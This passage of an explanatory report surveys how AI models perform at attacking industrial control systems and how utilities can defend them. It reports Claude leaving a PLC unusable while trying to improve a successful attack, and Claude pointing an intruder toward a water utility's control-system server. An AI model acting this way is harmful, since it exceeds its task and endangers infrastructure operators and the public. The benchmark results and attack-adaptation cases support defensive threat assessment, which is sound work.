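The five models' overall scores ranged from 43.3 per cent for GPT-5 nano, the smallest, to 86.4 per cent for GPT-5.1. The models knew substation terminology much better than they could operate a substation. Without additional software support, they averaged about 78 per cent on configuration files, 70 per cent on recorded traffic and 41 per cent on the live device.

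That gap narrowed when the researchers gave the models extra software support, which raised the average score across all tasks from 58.1 to 77.8 per cent. The low scores on live tasks are therefore weak evidence that substations are safe from such models. The test also involved no real protective relay, electricity or grid. Keppler and colleagues warn that their imitation devices do not reproduce manufacturers' own software. Opening a breaker in the test meant changing a value in a program, and the test did not simulate customers who might lose power.

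The security company Frenos asked models to plan whole attacks. Its researchers tested 10 models, gave them information about possible targets, and asked them to work out the steps to particular objectives. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of their attempts. Others did far worse:

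| Models tested by Frenos | Success at complete attack plans |
|---|---|
| Top three | About 90% |
| Three that Frenos placed at the frontier of capabilities | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, which makes the results hard to interpret. Oddly, three that it considered frontier models did worse than a free one, and outsiders cannot tell whether those three lacked the knowledge, declined the request or were poorly suited to the test. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test with the same models. Frenos sells security testing, so it benefits if industrial companies find the results alarming. Still, the wide spread of scores it reported makes the study more informative than a single headline figure would have.

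Frenos tested planning, but nobody carried out the plans. In 62 PLCBench runs, the agent found the right kind of value to change but did not produce the intended physical result. A correct plan removes some of the preparation that Assante and Lee described, but the attacker still has to make it work on equipment that may not match its documentation.

### Adapting an attack to another controller

Forescout Research – Vedere Labs, the research team of another security company, tested whether AI could help adapt an attack on one PLC to a similar model from the same manufacturer. Its researchers gave Claude a working attack they had already developed for the first model, Cybersecurity Dive reported on 1 September 2026. Success meant running their own code on the second PLC.

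The researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, which crashed the controller but did not take it over. They then took it over using Claude Opus 4.6. The work took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model usage, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*.

Daniel dos Santos, who heads research at Vedere Labs, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how." The researchers also steered it away from false leads. They were specialists who had attacked a similar device before, so the result does not show that a novice could do the same for $536. It is better evidence that a skilled team can extend its attacks to more equipment at low cost, which would weaken the protection utilities get from using different controller models.

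After its attack succeeded, Claude tried to improve it and left the PLC unusable. The team lost one device in the laboratory, but at a pump station, operators would lose control until someone replaced the PLC.

### What the tests leave out

| Test | What the model had at the start | What the set-up lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Access to the internal network | Defenders, and any penalty for setting off alerts |
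| Booz Allen | In the 16-minute scenario, a breach of the outer defences | A plant in service |
| PLCBench | A connection to the controller | Operators, defences and a physical plant |
| CritBench | Files, recordings or a connection to the device | Real devices and a physical process |
| Frenos | Information about the target | Any attempt to carry out the plan |
| Forescout | The researchers' own earlier attack | A plant in service |

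A model that tries many things quickly may set off alarms, but Cooling Tower has no penalty for that. In a well-monitored plant, somebody might notice within minutes and disconnect the model. For this reason, AISI says it cannot be sure Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. PLCBench also had no operator who might see the tank level climbing and switch the pump to manual.

These omissions matter less for poorly protected sites. Umbelino estimates that few OT networks are monitored, and a small town may have nobody watching its pumps at night. A test without defenders is fairly realistic for such a utility, but it probably greatly exaggerates the danger to a refinery with its own security team.

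PLCBench assumes that the attacker can already reach the controller. This is true where the controller is exposed to the internet, as in the water attacks of July 2026, but a utility with well-separated networks works hard to prevent it. The 31.3 per cent success rate is not the probability that an attack on a typical plant will succeed, because it leaves out the chance that the attacker reaches the controller.

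Zhou and colleagues also did not test whether the agent could cause physical damage. Holding a simulated tank at 85 per cent for 30 seconds shows that the agent briefly overcame the control program. To flood a building or burn out a motor, it might have to sustain the disturbance for much longer, despite relief valves, cut-off switches and people. In 40 of the 115 PLCBench runs in which the agent caused a five-second disturbance, it never sustained one for 30 seconds.

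The published results also do not measure uplift, because they do not include matched groups of people attempting the same industrial tasks with and without AI. AISI's estimate of 20 human hours for The Last Ones allows a rough comparison, but only for a corporate network. Forescout reported how long its team took with Claude, but nobody timed an equally skilled team without it. The results therefore show that models can do some of this work, but not how much they add for a novice or an expert.

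Failures in these tests are also poor evidence of what models cannot do. Zhou and colleagues counted a model's refusal to attack as an unsuccessful run, so some low scores may partly reflect safety training, which did not stop the Monterrey attacker. AISI found that its models were still improving as it approached the limit on how much text they could process in each range attempt, so a higher limit would probably have raised their scores.

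Results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measured length by how long a human expert would need. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend. Even at the 4.7-month pace, the tasks would have become about 2.8 times as long between May and December. The estimate covers IT tasks, and AISI does not treat it as a forecast, but it is a reason to treat the 3 in 10 result on Cooling Tower as specific to one model in May.

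## Does AI change the threat to infrastructure?

AI has made attacks on infrastructure faster to prepare. It has probably increased the number of people who could attempt one, though nobody has shown that more people are trying. No public evidence shows that AI has made the consequences of attacks worse. Specialists who seem to disagree about AI's effect on the threat are often talking about different aspects of it, such as speed or severity.

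### The case that it does

The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attacking industrial equipment takes specialist knowledge, which used to be scarce.
2. AI models supply part of that knowledge.
3. Many targets are weakly protected.
4. So more people can attack infrastructure, and each of them can do more.

Cary and Cebul (*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, 2020) wrote that a successful attacker needs a hacker's skill and an industrial engineer's knowledge. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain the devices or study technical manuals. Alspach (*How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, 2026) reports that the expertise and effort involved have often discouraged hackers.

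The five US agencies behind the August advisory on Siemens controllers (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) are the most prominent supporters of the claim that AI fills this gap. They say AI also helps attackers adapt to defensive measures. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was more guarded in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). It expected AI to help novice criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists, but "from a low base", and only highly capable states to get the full benefit in advanced operations. *AI and the Hydra Effect* (2025), an article in Small Wars Journal, goes furthest and warns that terrorist and criminal networks will exploit outdated OT faster than defenders can respond.

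Cary and Cebul concluded in 2020 that machine learning would make skilled attackers better without helping less skilled ones. They were writing about attackers who trained their own models on data stolen from a plant, which takes more expertise than an ordinary attack. A chatbot is already trained and can be used with plain-language requests, so their main reason for expecting novices not to benefit no longer applies.

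Few people dispute that many targets are weakly protected. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in June 2026 that many significant incidents are still possible "because the fundamentals are not in place", according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026).

### Was skill ever the limit?

The attackers who reached American water controllers in 2023 and July 2026 targeted internet-exposed devices with weak or default passwords. Such attacks already take little skill, so AI cannot make them much easier. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) describes two similar attacks in 2025, in which intruders misoperated a Norwegian dam for several hours and briefly stopped a small Polish hydroelectric plant. Both were apparently low-tech and tied to exposed equipment.

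The security consultancy TrustedSec makes a broader sceptical case in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*. It accepts that Claude Mythos is good at finding software flaws, but argues that most organisations have more trouble with stolen passwords, exposed services, known flaws and poor network segmentation.

The sceptics are right about the attacks that succeeded, but those attacks are weak evidence about the sites that intruders tried and gave up on, or never tried because the equipment was unfamiliar. If a lack of skill limited intruders anywhere, it was at those sites, which don't appear in the incident reports.

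Weak passwords also don't explain why attackers left so many easy targets alone. The July attackers targeted only a small fraction of the exposed industrial equipment in the United States. Perhaps few people wanted to attack the rest, or perhaps working through unfamiliar equipment took too long. AI helps only if the problem was time. Time seems to have mattered to at least some attackers, since those in the Siemens campaign used AI to write scripts faster.

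AI can also lead attackers to industrial equipment they were not looking for. At the Monterrey utility, Claude pointed out the server linked to the control systems to an intruder who had shown no interest in them. Dragos says this makes OT more visible to attackers already in the office network. It expects defenders to have less time between a breach of that network and an attempted attack on the plant.

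### Knowledge of the particular plant

AI models have been trained on many equipment manuals, but they have to get the details of a particular plant from the plant itself. For example, a manual explains how a certain make of controller stores its values, but not which value on a town's water tank controller is the level at which the pump stops.

Cary and Cebul report that past attackers stayed on a target for as long as seven months to acquire process comprehension, the industry's term for understanding how a facility's physical process works. Even skilled attackers make mistakes. In the 2017 attack on the Saudi petrochemical plant, an error in the malware caused the safety system to shut the plant down, which alerted the owners before the attackers could do any physical damage.

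AI can work out some of these details from a plant's own data. In one experiment that Cary and Cebul describe, researchers trained models on the historian records of a test water plant and used them to find 27 ways to overflow a simulated tank. The attacks also worked on the test plant itself. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues' agents handled unfamiliar systems without that kind of special training, as did the models in the Booz Allen tests that Townsend covered.

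The test water plant had no mechanical protection separate from its computers. A model can learn from readings how quickly a pump fills a tank, but a relief valve with no network connection may not appear in the readings until it opens. Cary and Cebul advised protecting the historian, the database that stores these readings, because whoever copies it can rehearse an attack elsewhere.

The need to understand the plant is therefore still a real obstacle to planned damage, though a smaller one than in 2020. It is much less of an obstacle to crude disruption. The July attackers could lock staff out of a controller without knowing what it controlled.

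### Intent and fear of retaliation

The most capable attackers already cause less disruption than they could. Horne said that the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that states were believed to be behind about 75 per cent of them. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) reports his warning that adversaries were "prepositioning", or gaining access now so that they can cause disruption during a conflict. He cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign against American infrastructure, as an example.

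Ginter and colleagues suggest that states also hold back because of cost. Defenders learn to recognise an expensive attack tool once it has been used, so a state's hackers will choose the cheapest one that works. The report advises defenders to assume that states can do considerably more than they have shown. Waterfall, which co-produced the report, sells hardware designed to stop such attackers, but the reasoning is sound.

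AI does little to change the fear of retaliation. A government that expects missiles or sanctions in return for causing a blackout has the same reason to hold back, however quickly its hackers can write scripts. Attackers' intent can also change much faster than technology. The war with Iran, for example, explains the timing of the spring 2026 campaign at least as well as AI does.

Deterrence depends on the victim knowing whom to blame, and AI could make that harder. When only a few states can carry out a certain attack, there are few suspects. If AI let dozens of groups do it, a state might expect to escape punishment. There is no documented case of a state reasoning this way, but the US government had not formally named the July attackers four months later, even though the methods were simple.

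Peterson (2026) argues in *The OT Cyber Incident and Threat Dichotomy* that much of the disagreement among OT specialists comes from accepting only one of two true statements. The first is that cyber incidents, excluding ransomware on IT systems, have caused less than 1 per cent of OT outages and the related financial losses. The second is that a skilled and motivated attacker could cause a serious or catastrophic incident at many sites in almost every sector. If he is right about both, attackers with the necessary skill and motive have been rare, and AI can make attackers more skilled but doesn't give them a motive.

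### More attackers, faster attacks or worse consequences

| Possible change | Evidence for it | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster attacks | AI wrote tools in hours at Monterrey; five US agencies report the same trend | Timed comparisons with and without AI | Well supported |
| More attackers | An intruder with no apparent OT knowledge tried to reach a control system | A rise in attacks that investigators can trace to AI | Plausible |
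| Worse consequences | Laboratory tests only | Any physical disruption linked to AI | Not supported so far |

Counts of past attacks don't show whether there are more attackers. Waterfall's count of attacks fell in 2025, mostly because ransomware declined, but attacks by states and hacktivists, who aim to cause physical effects, doubled to 14.

With only 21 attacks across the two years, chance alone would put at least 14 of them in the later year about one time in ten if the underlying rate had not changed. Five of those 14 were also clearly linked to the war in Ukraine. The doubling from 7 to 14 may be real, but it is not evidence of AI's influence.

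The NCSC judged in 2025 that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Models have since carried out long attacks alone, but a model has been shown to reach control systems that way only in simulated networks. The attacks with the most serious physical effects, such as Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts, predate today's AI models.

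Speed could still increase the total harm without making any single attack worse, because a faster attacker can reach more places.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker has 2,000 hours, about a year's work, and a list of 1,000 exposed sites. These figures are invented. At 20 hours a site, he can try 100 of them. If AI cuts the time to 2 hours, he can try all 1,000. If one attempt in ten disrupts service, he causes 10 disruptions without AI and 100 with it.

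In general, the number of disruptions is

p × min(N, T ÷ h)

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, N is the number of exposed sites, T is the attacker's time and h is the hours each site takes. The attacker runs out of either time or targets, whichever comes first. The table shows what happens as utilities take sites offline.

| Exposed sites | Disruptions at 20 hours a site | Disruptions at 2 hours a site |
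|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 500 | 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 |

Taking 500 sites offline makes no difference to the slow attacker, who never gets through his list, but it halves the harm the fast attacker does. Taking 900 offline reduces the fast attacker to 10 disruptions, the same as the slow one, so AI gives him no advantage. If AI has made attackers faster, taking exposed equipment offline prevents more harm than it used to.

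This holds only if there is no other route to the sites that have gone offline. With 100 sites left, the fast attacker finishes in 200 hours and has 1,800 hours to look for another route. The private mobile network that let attackers into the smaller Polish heat and power plant was one such route.

The success rate might not stay at one in ten either, because well-run utilities would probably disconnect their equipment first, leaving the most neglected sites exposed. If three attempts in ten succeeded at the last 100 sites, the attacker would cause 30 disruptions.

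### Why AI-found flaws weigh more on OT

AI models have become good at finding software flaws, including some that went unnoticed for years. Vendors then issue patches to fix them, and attackers look for systems that haven't been patched yet. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Computer Weekly quotes him as expecting a "forced correction" of old weaknesses in all types of software.

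The NCSC's 2025 assessment said that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. This change alone affects offices more than plants. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a flaw and now need 5. An office that patches within 7 days used to patch in time and is now vulnerable for up to 2 days. A plant that waits 180 days for a maintenance shutdown was already vulnerable for 150 days and is now vulnerable for 175.

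A large number of flaws is a bigger problem for a plant than for an office, because unpatched flaws pile up between shutdowns. If two relevant flaws appear each month, an office that patches weekly rarely has more than one outstanding, while a plant that patches once a year has 24 by the time it shuts down. If AI tripled the rate, the office would have one or two outstanding and the plant would have 72. Engineers have to test each patch, so the plant may not get through all 72 in one shutdown.

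Reported flaws in industrial control systems were rising before the latest AI models arrived. Infosecurity Magazine's *Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities Hit Record Highs* (2026) reports that 508 security advisories covered 2,155 flaws in 2025, up from 67 advisories and 103 flaws in 2011. Dialectica, citing Dragos, reports that 26 per cent of the 2025 advisories it examined offered no patch or other mitigation from the vendor.

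Most of the 2,155 flaws from 2025 may never matter. Patching does not make a controller harder to command if it accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* relays advice to focus on the 3 per cent of flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, instead of patching in bulk. If that share applied to the 2025 flaws, about 65 would be urgent.

But the 3 per cent reflects what attackers have found worth the effort so far, and AI reduces that effort. In June 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known weaknesses in ageing infrastructure technology. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* quotes Horne's prediction that many flaws "organizations tolerate today will be exploited in conflict tomorrow". Old flaws that owners tolerate may therefore be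 a greater danger to OT than new ones that AI discovers.

### How far AI helps defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Anthropic gave major technology and finance companies early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its scheme for securing critical software. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026), OT companies complained that the scheme had initially left them out. American Water, one of the largest regulated US water utilities, discussed the model with the White House's cyber office.

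Access improved in October, when Anthropic enlisted 11 firms to bring Claude to OT defenders, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. At the same time, the company began sending AI-written flaw reports that no person had reviewed to open-source projects that asked for them. Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to check them themselves.

Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, told Nextgov/FCW that access to Mythos doesn't fix a company's flaws and that companies would have to decide where to start. Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* argues that AI will speed up the writing of patches but that plants can't install them at that pace. Suppose a vendor takes 60 days to write a patch, the utility takes 30 to test it, and the next shutdown is 180 days after that. If AI cut the writing to 5 days, the total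 would fall from 270 days to 215, about a fifth.

AI should help defenders more with equipment that hasn't been sold yet, because vendors can fix flaws before a plant depends on it. It should also help on office networks, where staff can patch quickly and where many intrusions into OT begin. Neither benefit does much to protect a 15-year-old controller that is already exposed to the internet.

The benefits will also be uneven. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, and expected a divide between systems that keep pace and a large number that don't. A town with one water operator is likely to fall behind.

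The advice for equipment that owners can't patch is to make it harder to reach. *Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's NCSC, tells organisations to find out which of their systems are accessible from the internet and whether they need to be, and singles out OT and older systems. *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026), from the network equipment maker Cisco, recommends segmentation, close monitoring and firewalls that can block known attacks before they reach the device.

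## What does network segmentation stop?

Segmentation stops attackers who rely on an open route to the controllers, as most known attackers of water utilities have. It only delays an attacker who is already in the office network, and it does little against one who logs in through a connection the owner has approved, such as a contractor's.

### Taking controllers off the public internet

In May 2025, CISA, the FBI, the EPA and the Department of Energy issued *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*. Its first recommendation is to remove OT connections to the public internet. The agencies say attackers find exposed equipment quickly with search engines and reuse the same simple tools on it. The other four recommendations are to change default passwords, secure any necessary remote access, separate IT from OT, and stay able to run the process by hand.

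An owner can often take a controller off the internet without stopping the process, which makes this quicker than patching. At the hilltop tank, the utility could ask the carrier to withdraw the modem's public address, or set the modem's firewall to refuse outside connections. The controller would keep filling the tank using its own depth sensor, and an internet scan would not find it. But if the control centre used the same public address, the utility would need to set up another route first, or operators would lose their view of the tank.

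The owner has to find the exposed equipment before removing it. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's NCSC published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, recommends scanning every public address an organisation owns, including those it believes are unused. It also suggests getting the addresses of equipment that third parties have connected, which is how the town would learn about its integrator's modem. These scans do not find radio links, and the NCSC warns that an unsecured one inside the plant may be missing from the network diagrams. Vitek Boden attacked Maroochy's sewage pumps over such a link.

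Small sites may still need a cellular connection. After the July 2026 attacks, the FBI and EPA suggested several private alternatives, including a private access point name, which puts a customer's modems on a closed network run by the carrier. This hides the controller from internet scans but not necessarily from other users of the closed network. Attackers reached the smaller Polish heat and power plant through another customer's site on such a network.

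An allowlist would have made that harder. It contains the only addresses from which a controller or firewall accepts connections. The tank's controller might accept connections only from the control centre, for example. But the list identifies a computer rather than the person using it, so an intruder who takes over the control-centre computer can still send commands.

### Remote access through a gateway

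Integrators and on-call staff often have good reasons to connect from elsewhere. The NCSC recommends a brokered connection, in which the outsider connects to an intermediary that relays the session to the equipment. At the hilltop tank, it could work like this:

1. The tank site opens an outgoing connection to a secure gateway that the utility runs. The site accepts no incoming connections, so strangers who scan it get no reply.
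2. An engineer at the integrator logs in to the gateway with a personal account and a second proof of identity.
3. The utility switches on the engineer's access for the length of the job, which the NCSC calls just-in-time access.
4. The gateway relays the session to that one controller and records it.
5. The utility switches the access off again.

Both the NCSC and CISA specify that the second proof of identity should resist phishing. A code sent by text message does not, because an attacker can trick an engineer into typing it into a fake login page, then use it on the real one seconds later. A physical security key responds only to the genuine site, so a fake page cannot collect a login that works.

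An attacker who takes over a gateway may reach every site behind it. The NCSC still prefers one well-protected route over a separate virtual private network (VPN), or encrypted tunnel, for each contractor. This seems right for a small utility. A town with one water operator can't keep 20 contractors' connections up to date, but it might manage one gateway or pay somebody to.

### Layers, zones and conduits

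Taking the tank off the internet does not protect the town's treatment plant from an intruder in the utility's offices. Engineers guard against this with the Purdue model, which allows traffic only between neighbouring levels, so no office computer can connect directly to a PLC.

The most important boundary is between the offices and the plant. Planners want the plant's readings, but a direct connection to its historian, the database that stores them, would give an intruder a way in. Utilities avoid this with a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network between IT and OT where connections from both sides end. The plant's historian sends a copy of its data, ideally over a one-way link, to a second historian in the DMZ, which the planners query. An intruder in the offices could reach the copy, but would have to take over that server and get through another firewall to reach the plant.

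The Purdue model says little about equipment on the same level. The PLC that doses chlorine and the one that runs the hilltop pump are both at level 1, though a mistake with the chlorine could be far more dangerous. The IEC 62443 standards, an international series on the security of industrial control systems, therefore group equipment by its security needs. A zone is a group of equipment with similar needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. The town might divide its system like this:

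| Zone | What it contains | Conduits |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | Email, billing, planning | To the historian copy in the DMZ |
| DMZ | Historian copy, remote-access gateway | Readings from the control room; approved engineers' sessions to the plant |
| Control room | Operators' screens, SCADA server, main historian | To the dosing and pumping zones |
| Chemical dosing | Dosing PLC and its sensors | To the control room only, apart from approved sessions |
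| Pumping and storage | Pump PLCs, hilltop tank | To the control room only, apart from approved sessions |

With this layout, an intruder who got in through the tank's modem would have no direct path to the chlorine.

IEC 62443 also sets target security levels for zones, from 1 to 4, according to the attacker the zone should withstand. Level 2 is meant for attackers with simple means and general skills, and level 3 for attackers who know industrial systems. AI makes that distinction less reliable, since an intruder can now ask a model about industrial systems. A utility that chose level 2 for its pumps because few intruders understood PLCs therefore has reason to reconsider.

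Owners can divide a zone further, which the NCSC calls micro-segmentation. Suppose the plant has 40 devices on one network. Then 780 pairs of devices can communicate (40 × 39 ÷ 2), and an intruder on one device can try the other 39. Four separate zones of ten devices have 180 such pairs (4 × 45), plus any pairs connected through conduits. If each sensor can communicate only with its own controller, the number falls to a few dozen.

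Several kinds of filter can enforce these boundaries. The NCSC's minimum is a fixed list of which addresses and services may communicate. More capable firewalls also track whether a message belongs to a legitimate connection. The most detailed method, deep packet inspection, examines the contents of each message, so a firewall could let a planning program read the tank's level but block changes to its setpoint. The firewall has to decrypt encrypted messages before it can inspect them, and an attacker who takes over the firewall can then read or alter that traffic.

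### Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted IT systems at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Colonial shut down the whole pipeline on the morning of Friday 7 May and restarted it the following Wednesday afternoon. Many filling stations ran dry.

Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators a month later that investigators had not confirmed any evidence of the attackers in the OT system (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). The boundary between IT and OT may have held, or the attackers may never have tried to cross it. Blount said that DarkSide typically doesn't attack OT.

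The company shut down the pipeline anyway, partly because nobody could tell whether the attackers could change its pressure or flow. Blount said this uncertainty was a major factor in the decision, and that the company probably did not have an answer for days. Staff drove more than 29,000 miles along the 5,500-mile pipeline to look for physical damage and read pressure gauges by eye.

Colonial also had to restore critical IT systems before it could restart safely, so its pipeline depended on computers outside the OT network. A firewall can't remove that dependence. The town's plant would have the same problem if its operators could get the dosing schedule only from an office server. The NCSC now advises owners to ask, before they add a connection, whether the failure of a business system could force an industrial process to stop.

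The US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, also blamed weak preparation. It inspected Colonial's control rooms in 2020, concluded that the company had probably failed to plan adequately for shutting down and restarting by hand, and raised the problem with Colonial before the attack. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company* reports that the regulator proposed penalties of $986,400 and alleged that inadequate planning had added to the attack's national impact.

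To avoid a similar shutdown, the NCSC recommends that owners prepare and test an isolation plan. A plant with well-defined conduits can cut off one compromised contractor and keep the rest running, while a plant with a flat network, meaning one with no internal boundaries, may have to cut every outside connection at once. Isolation can also help during an attack. In July 2026, Plymouth, Minnesota, disconnected compromised controllers from the cellular network and ran its water towers and sewage pumps by hand, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026).

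### How AI agents cope with more layers

In *RangeFactory* (August 2026), Jiang, Wang and colleagues measured how much harder an attack becomes for an AI agent that has to cross several networks in turn. They built 1,148 simulated company networks, each with three layers, and every layer contained a machine with a known flaw. The agent could reach an inner layer only after breaking into the one before it, and it had an hour and 300 turns.

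| Model | Broke into the first layer | Broke into all three | Share of first-layer successes that went on to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

Two extra network layers nearly halved the weakest model's success rate but cut that of the strongest, Kimi K3, by only a quarter. Kimi K3 reached the second layer in 64.2 per cent of runs, and each additional layer stopped about 13 per cent of the runs that had got that far. At that rate, halving its success rate would take five extra layers, more than most small utilities could maintain.

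These results came from runs in which Jiang and colleagues told the agent which services the target machines ran, which known flaws they had and which credentials it needed. When Kimi K3 had only the entry address and the goal, it completed 15.4 per cent of runs. Adding a map of the network raised that to only 20.1 per cent. A stolen inventory of a plant's software, flaws and passwords would probably help an AI agent much more than a stolen network diagram.

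Larger networks also slowed the agents. Kimi K3 succeeded in 60.8 per cent of runs when about seven machines were visible and 50.2 per cent when about 50 were, while its median time rose from 33 to 57 minutes. Since the limit was an hour, some of the additional failures may have happened only because it ran out of time, which would matter less to a real attacker.

The experiment can't show how often segmentation stops an AI agent, because the researchers kept only networks in which another agent, given instructions, had already completed the whole attack. A layer with no usable flaw would have stopped every run. The networks also imitated offices and had no industrial equipment, so the results apply best to the part of an attack before the intruder reaches OT.

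Network layers also delay attackers less as models improve. One version of Claude Mythos Preview did not get through AISI's Cooling Tower range in April 2026, but the next version sometimes did in May. A boundary that used to delay an intruder for days may soon delay an AI agent for less than an hour. The delay helps defenders only if someone is monitoring the network, which is rare in OT.

### How often is segmentation in place?

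There is little good data on what network segmentation stops. Dragos reported that about half of the industrial customers it assessed in 2022 had poor segmentation, down from 77 per cent the year before. About half also used the same login systems for IT and OT, so a password stolen in the office could work in the plant. These companies had hired a specialist to examine their networks, so they may not be typical of small water utilities. The figures are also four years old.

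Nobody seems to have published a reliable rate for how often segmentation stops an intrusion. Owners rarely report an attacker who got into the office network and went no further, and may never learn that the attacker was trying to reach the plant. Investigated attacks are therefore a biased sample, but they show how boundaries fail. Attackers got in through stolen remote-access passwords in Ukraine in 2015, through a shared mobile network at the smaller Polish plant, and probably through a poorly separated router in Lviv.

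The best documented success for segmentation is the Monterrey water utility, where an intruder found the server that led to the control systems but failed to guess its password. The password therefore mattered at least as much as the network boundary.

### How boundaries wear out

Firewalls, gateways and modems have software flaws of their own, and attackers can reach some of these devices directly from the internet. The NCSC wants owners to update them by default and replace them before the manufacturer's support ends. It also warns against using obsolete products as security controls, and treats segmentation around an obsolete controller as a temporary measure until the owner can replace the controller.

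Boundary devices are easier to patch than controllers because an owner can often update them without stopping the process. The town could patch its gateway on a weekday morning while the pumps kept running. As AI shortens the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks, utilities should patch these devices as quickly as an office would and not wait for a maintenance shutdown.

The computer that manages the firewall also needs protection. If the town's contractor changes the rules from the same laptop he uses for email, an attacker who takes over the laptop can change them too. The NCSC's rule is that the managing device should be at least as trusted as the device it manages.

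Firewall rules also accumulate. An engineer might open a path for a weekend's work and forget to close it, or leave before anyone asks what it was for. If the town made one temporary exception a month and forgot to remove one in four, it would have 15 unexplained openings after five years. Colonial's attackers probably entered through a similar leftover. Blount said they appeared to have used an old VPN profile that nobody was meant to be using, which required only a password and had not shown up in the company's security tests. CISA warns that integrators, service providers and manufacturers' default settings can also introduce such mistakes.

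Contractors' accounts are a particular weakness because they are meant to cross the boundary. The NCSC describes a flat network with VPN access for vendors, where a contractor servicing one machine can connect to all the others. If several of the contractor's employees share an account, the utility can't tell who used it, and the account may still work after one of them leaves. An integrator that reuses one password across its customers exposes all of them at once, even those that have carefully divided their networks into zones. The August 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA urges owners to pass its instructions on to their integrators and to check for unauthorised routes between the corporate and industrial networks.

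Giving each person an account that reaches only the equipment their job requires would limit the damage, as would giving read-only access to programs that only need to read data. The NCSC recommends that monitoring and business systems have no direct control over OT, so that an attacker who takes over the town's leak-detection software, for example, can't use it to stop a pump.

Secure remote access also depends on cryptography, which hides the session from eavesdroppers and proves each side's identity to the other. An attacker who could forge that proof might pose as an engineer, and the firewall would treat the connection as legitimate.

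On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They named no algorithms, so a utility can't tell from the statement whether its remote-access equipment is affected. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both are now moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

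Utilities don't need to shut down remote access over this, but they should ask their suppliers when gateways and modems will support the new standards. The NCSC had already recommended in January that owners choose equipment whose algorithms they can replace. This matters more in OT than in an office, because a modem bought this year might still be in use at the pump station in 2040. The old controllers behind it often use no cryptography, so the town should upgrade its gateway and modems first.

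## What does a data diode guarantee?

A data diode guarantees that nobody can send data into a plant through one particular link, even if they control every computer on the far side. Its hardware physically lets data travel in only one direction, so it has no rules for an attacker to rewrite or a contractor to forget. The guarantee covers only that link, so the diode can't stop malicious software that arrives on a memory stick or through a modem at a remote pump station.

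### How the device works

An ordinary fibre-optic link has a light source and a light sensor at each end, so both ends can send and receive. A diode has only the source on the plant side and only the sensor on the other. Suppose the town puts one between its treatment plant and its offices, so that planners can see the plant's readings:

1. A server inside the plant collects new readings from the historian.
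2. It strips off the network addresses, numbers the readings and passes them to the light source, which sends them down the fibre as flashes.
3. The sensor on the office side turns the flashes back into data.
4. A second server writes the readings into a copy of the historian, which the planners use.

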